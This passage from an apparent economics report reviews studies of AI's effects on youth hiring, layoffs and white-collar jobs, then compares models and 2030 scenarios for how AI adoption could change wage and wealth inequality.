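Other studies agree more about hiring than about unemployment. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively was no different from employment at other firms. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reported weaker demand for novices in the US and on freelancing websites, but negligible effects in Denmark. On the freelancing websites, demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%.

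In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. A broader rate that also counts graduates who wanted a job but were not looking was nearly two percentage points higher, but it had not risen significantly either. Young people whom employers in AI-exposed fields no longer hire may be taking other jobs, in which case the main harm would be lower pay.

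Studies of layoffs have mostly found no effect from AI. Hartley and colleagues found no significant effect on job postings or moves out of work, although American workers on average put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at one in five. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found no clear link between AI use and employment.

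American employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, and the government raised its figures for August and September by a combined 84,000, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). But Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported an estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, mainly because employers hired fewer people. That estimate depends on the assumption that the trend would have continued, and AI is only one possible reason it did not.

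Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counted 75,321 announced job cuts in November, up 71% from October and the most for any November since 2022. Employers attributed 28% of them to AI. *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026) noted that consumer goods makers and insurers were now giving this reason, as well as technology companies. Even so, total cuts from January to November were 41% lower than a year earlier, and unemployment was 4.1% in October.

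The Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) put planned job cuts linked to AI at 142,393 for those eleven months, about one in 1,100 American jobs. Employers choose the reasons they announce, and blaming AI may sound better to investors than blaming weak sales. The count also leaves out firms that stop hiring without cutting jobs.

SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had gained a promotion or other advancement related to it. Workers may misjudge AI's role in either outcome, and they can't report losing jobs that employers never advertised.

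Job losses could affect inequality far more than a wage premium does. If a share u of workers lose all their earnings, the Gini coefficient G for the whole workforce becomes:

G′ = u + (1 − u)G

If pay is spread as in the earlier example, G is about 33, and each 1% of workers who lose their earnings adds about 0.67 points. Losing 0.4% of jobs would therefore raise G about as much as a 5% pay premium for the 45% of workers who use AI. The job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026 would add less than 0.1 points even if none of those workers found another job. The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs would add about 0.6 points if AI explained all of them and nobody found other work, which is unlikely.

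In the same comparison, the difference is larger for young people. About 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in the payroll records were in exposed occupations in 2022. If those occupations had grown at the same rate as the others, the age group would now have about 12% more jobs. This figure is probably too high, because some people who were not hired in exposed occupations took jobs in the others. But even a small part of the shortfall would cost young workers more, on average, than the 0.75% that a 15-point adoption gap would cost a group that adopts AI late.

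### Published projections

Several models of AI's long-run effect on inequality give different results, largely because they rest on different assumptions about how AI affects workers in the jobs it enters. None of them includes workers' caution as a reason for late adoption.

Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, modeled Britain. Using a survey of 28,588 workers, they found that about 60% of workers near the top of the income distribution had highly exposed jobs, compared with about 15% near the bottom. In their model, pay in an occupation z is:

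w_z = (1 − α_z) × (η_z / l_z) × Y

Here α_z is the share of tasks that machines do, η_z is the occupation's weight in the economy, l_z is the number of workers in it, and Y is total output. When AI takes over tasks, α_z rises and pushes pay down, while growth in Y pushes everyone's pay up.

Suppose two occupations have equal weights, and machines do 40% of the tasks in both. AI raises that share to 50% in one occupation and raises total output by 10%. Pay falls by 8.3% in the exposed occupation and rises by 10% in the other. If AI also makes the exposed workers' remaining tasks more valuable, so that their occupation's weight rises by a tenth and the other's falls by a tenth, pay instead rises by 0.8% in the exposed occupation and falls by 1% in the other. The effect on inequality therefore depends on whether AI mainly replaces well-paid workers or makes them more productive.

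The IMF economists ran three versions of the model. In the first two, they assumed AI would raise the share of income going to capital by 5.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2048, as much as earlier automation had between 1980 and 2014.

| Version | When firms use AI | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only replaces workers | Wherever it can do the task | −1.7 points | +7.2 points | +10.6% |
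| AI also makes some workers' tasks more valuable | Wherever it can do the task | −0.2 points | +7.2 points | +10.6% |
| Firms choose how much AI to adopt | Where it saves more than it costs | −3.9 points | +13.7 points | +20.7% |

Wage inequality falls in all three versions because AI replaces highly paid work. It falls most when firms choose which tasks to automate, since they save more by automating a lawyer's task than a receptionist's. Wealth inequality rises because well-paid people own more shares and other investments, whose returns go up.

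The model has no unemployment, and workers cannot change occupation or decide whether to use AI. Households are cautious, with a relative risk aversion of 2, but their caution applies to their investments, not to AI. This suggests that risk attitude could matter through investment, since cautious people who avoid shares would miss much of the gain whether or not they used a chatbot.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) instead divides workers by their relationship to AI. Some do work that AI can replace, such as routine coding or translation. Others, such as machine learning engineers, help build AI. A third group, including nurses and managers, does neither. Firms adopt AI once it is productive enough to compete with the workers it can replace, so adoption depends on productivity, not on anyone's attitude.

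From then on, those workers can earn no more than it costs to buy AI that does the same job. While firms are replacing them, the ratio of AI builders' pay (w_C) to theirs (w_S) is:

w_C / w_S = (Φ × A)^(1/c)

A is AI's productivity, c is the share of the cost of making AI that goes to its builders, and Φ is a constant. If c is one-half, a 10% rise in AI's productivity raises the ratio by 21%, however many workers there are of each kind. Replaceable workers' pay falls even though total output rises, while the pay of nurses and managers grows in line with output. A bold translator who learns AI early but stays in translation would still be paid less.

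The two models differ on wage inequality mainly because of which workers AI replaces. In the British model, it replaces many of the best-paid workers, while in Jackson and Kanik's, some of the best-paid are the engineers who build it. Jackson and Kanik also show that a monopoly seller would charge more for AI, which would slow adoption and limit the rise in wage inequality but reduce output.

*Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated repeated AI shocks to a labor market based on Chinese data, using language models to make the simulated decisions. Both the Gini coefficient and the ratio of top to bottom earnings kept rising. The result held when the researchers changed the language model, but different models may have the same assumptions built in about how workers and employers behave.

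Differences between countries may be larger than those within them. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, assume that adoption depends on a country's industries, preparedness and access to data and technology, and project that AI will widen income gaps between countries. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, estimate that AI already saves time worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP, but that its use in developing economies is largely confined to a small group of professionals. One obstacle they identify is the lack of English as an official language, which can limit workers' use of AI regardless of their attitude to risk.

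### Scenarios for 2030

The table applies the variance formula to five possible outcomes. All start with a worker at the 90th percentile earning 4.65 times as much as one at the 10th, and all except the fourth assume that adopters already earned 25% more than other workers.

| Scenario | Adoption | Effect on users' pay | Pay ratio | Change in wage Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gains, wide use | 80% | +2% | 4.67 | +0.1 points |
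| Moderate gains at the May 2026 adoption rate | 45% | +5% | 4.72 | +0.3 points |
| Lock-in | 60% | +15% | 4.89 | +1.0 points |
| Catch-up | 100% | +8% for a worker one standard deviation below average pay, +2% for one above | 4.31 | −1.6 points |
| Adopters' skills lose value | 60% | −5% | 4.60 | −0.2 points |

The most likely outcome for pay by 2030 is small gains with wide use. Adoption has risen for most of the period since 2024, and users' pay premium is below 2% in the best evidence so far. If new wage records from 2025 and 2026 show a clear rise in users' pay compared with similar colleagues, the moderate scenario or lock-in would become more likely.

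Lock-in would require a large premium that does not shrink as more people learn to use AI. The warning signs would be that adoption levels off among lower-paid workers and that employers keep training mainly managers. Lock-in would be less likely if more frontline staff received support, or if the tools were simple enough that practice made little difference.

The catch-up figure is a best case, because it assumes that everyone uses AI and that employers pay weaker workers for their larger gains. Catch-up could happen sooner within jobs such as customer support, where workers do similar tasks, than across the whole economy. The Kenyan result suggests that it also depends on help with choosing what to use AI for.

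When adopters' skills lose value, pay inequality falls slightly, even though the early adopters are worse off. But the table covers only people with jobs. If 1% of workers also lost all their earnings, the Gini coefficient for the whole workforce would rise by about 0.4 points instead of falling by 0.2. That outcome would be more likely if the shortfall among young workers spread to experienced ones, or if layoffs in exposed occupations rose in national data. It would be less likely if entry-level hiring recovered while AI use kept growing.
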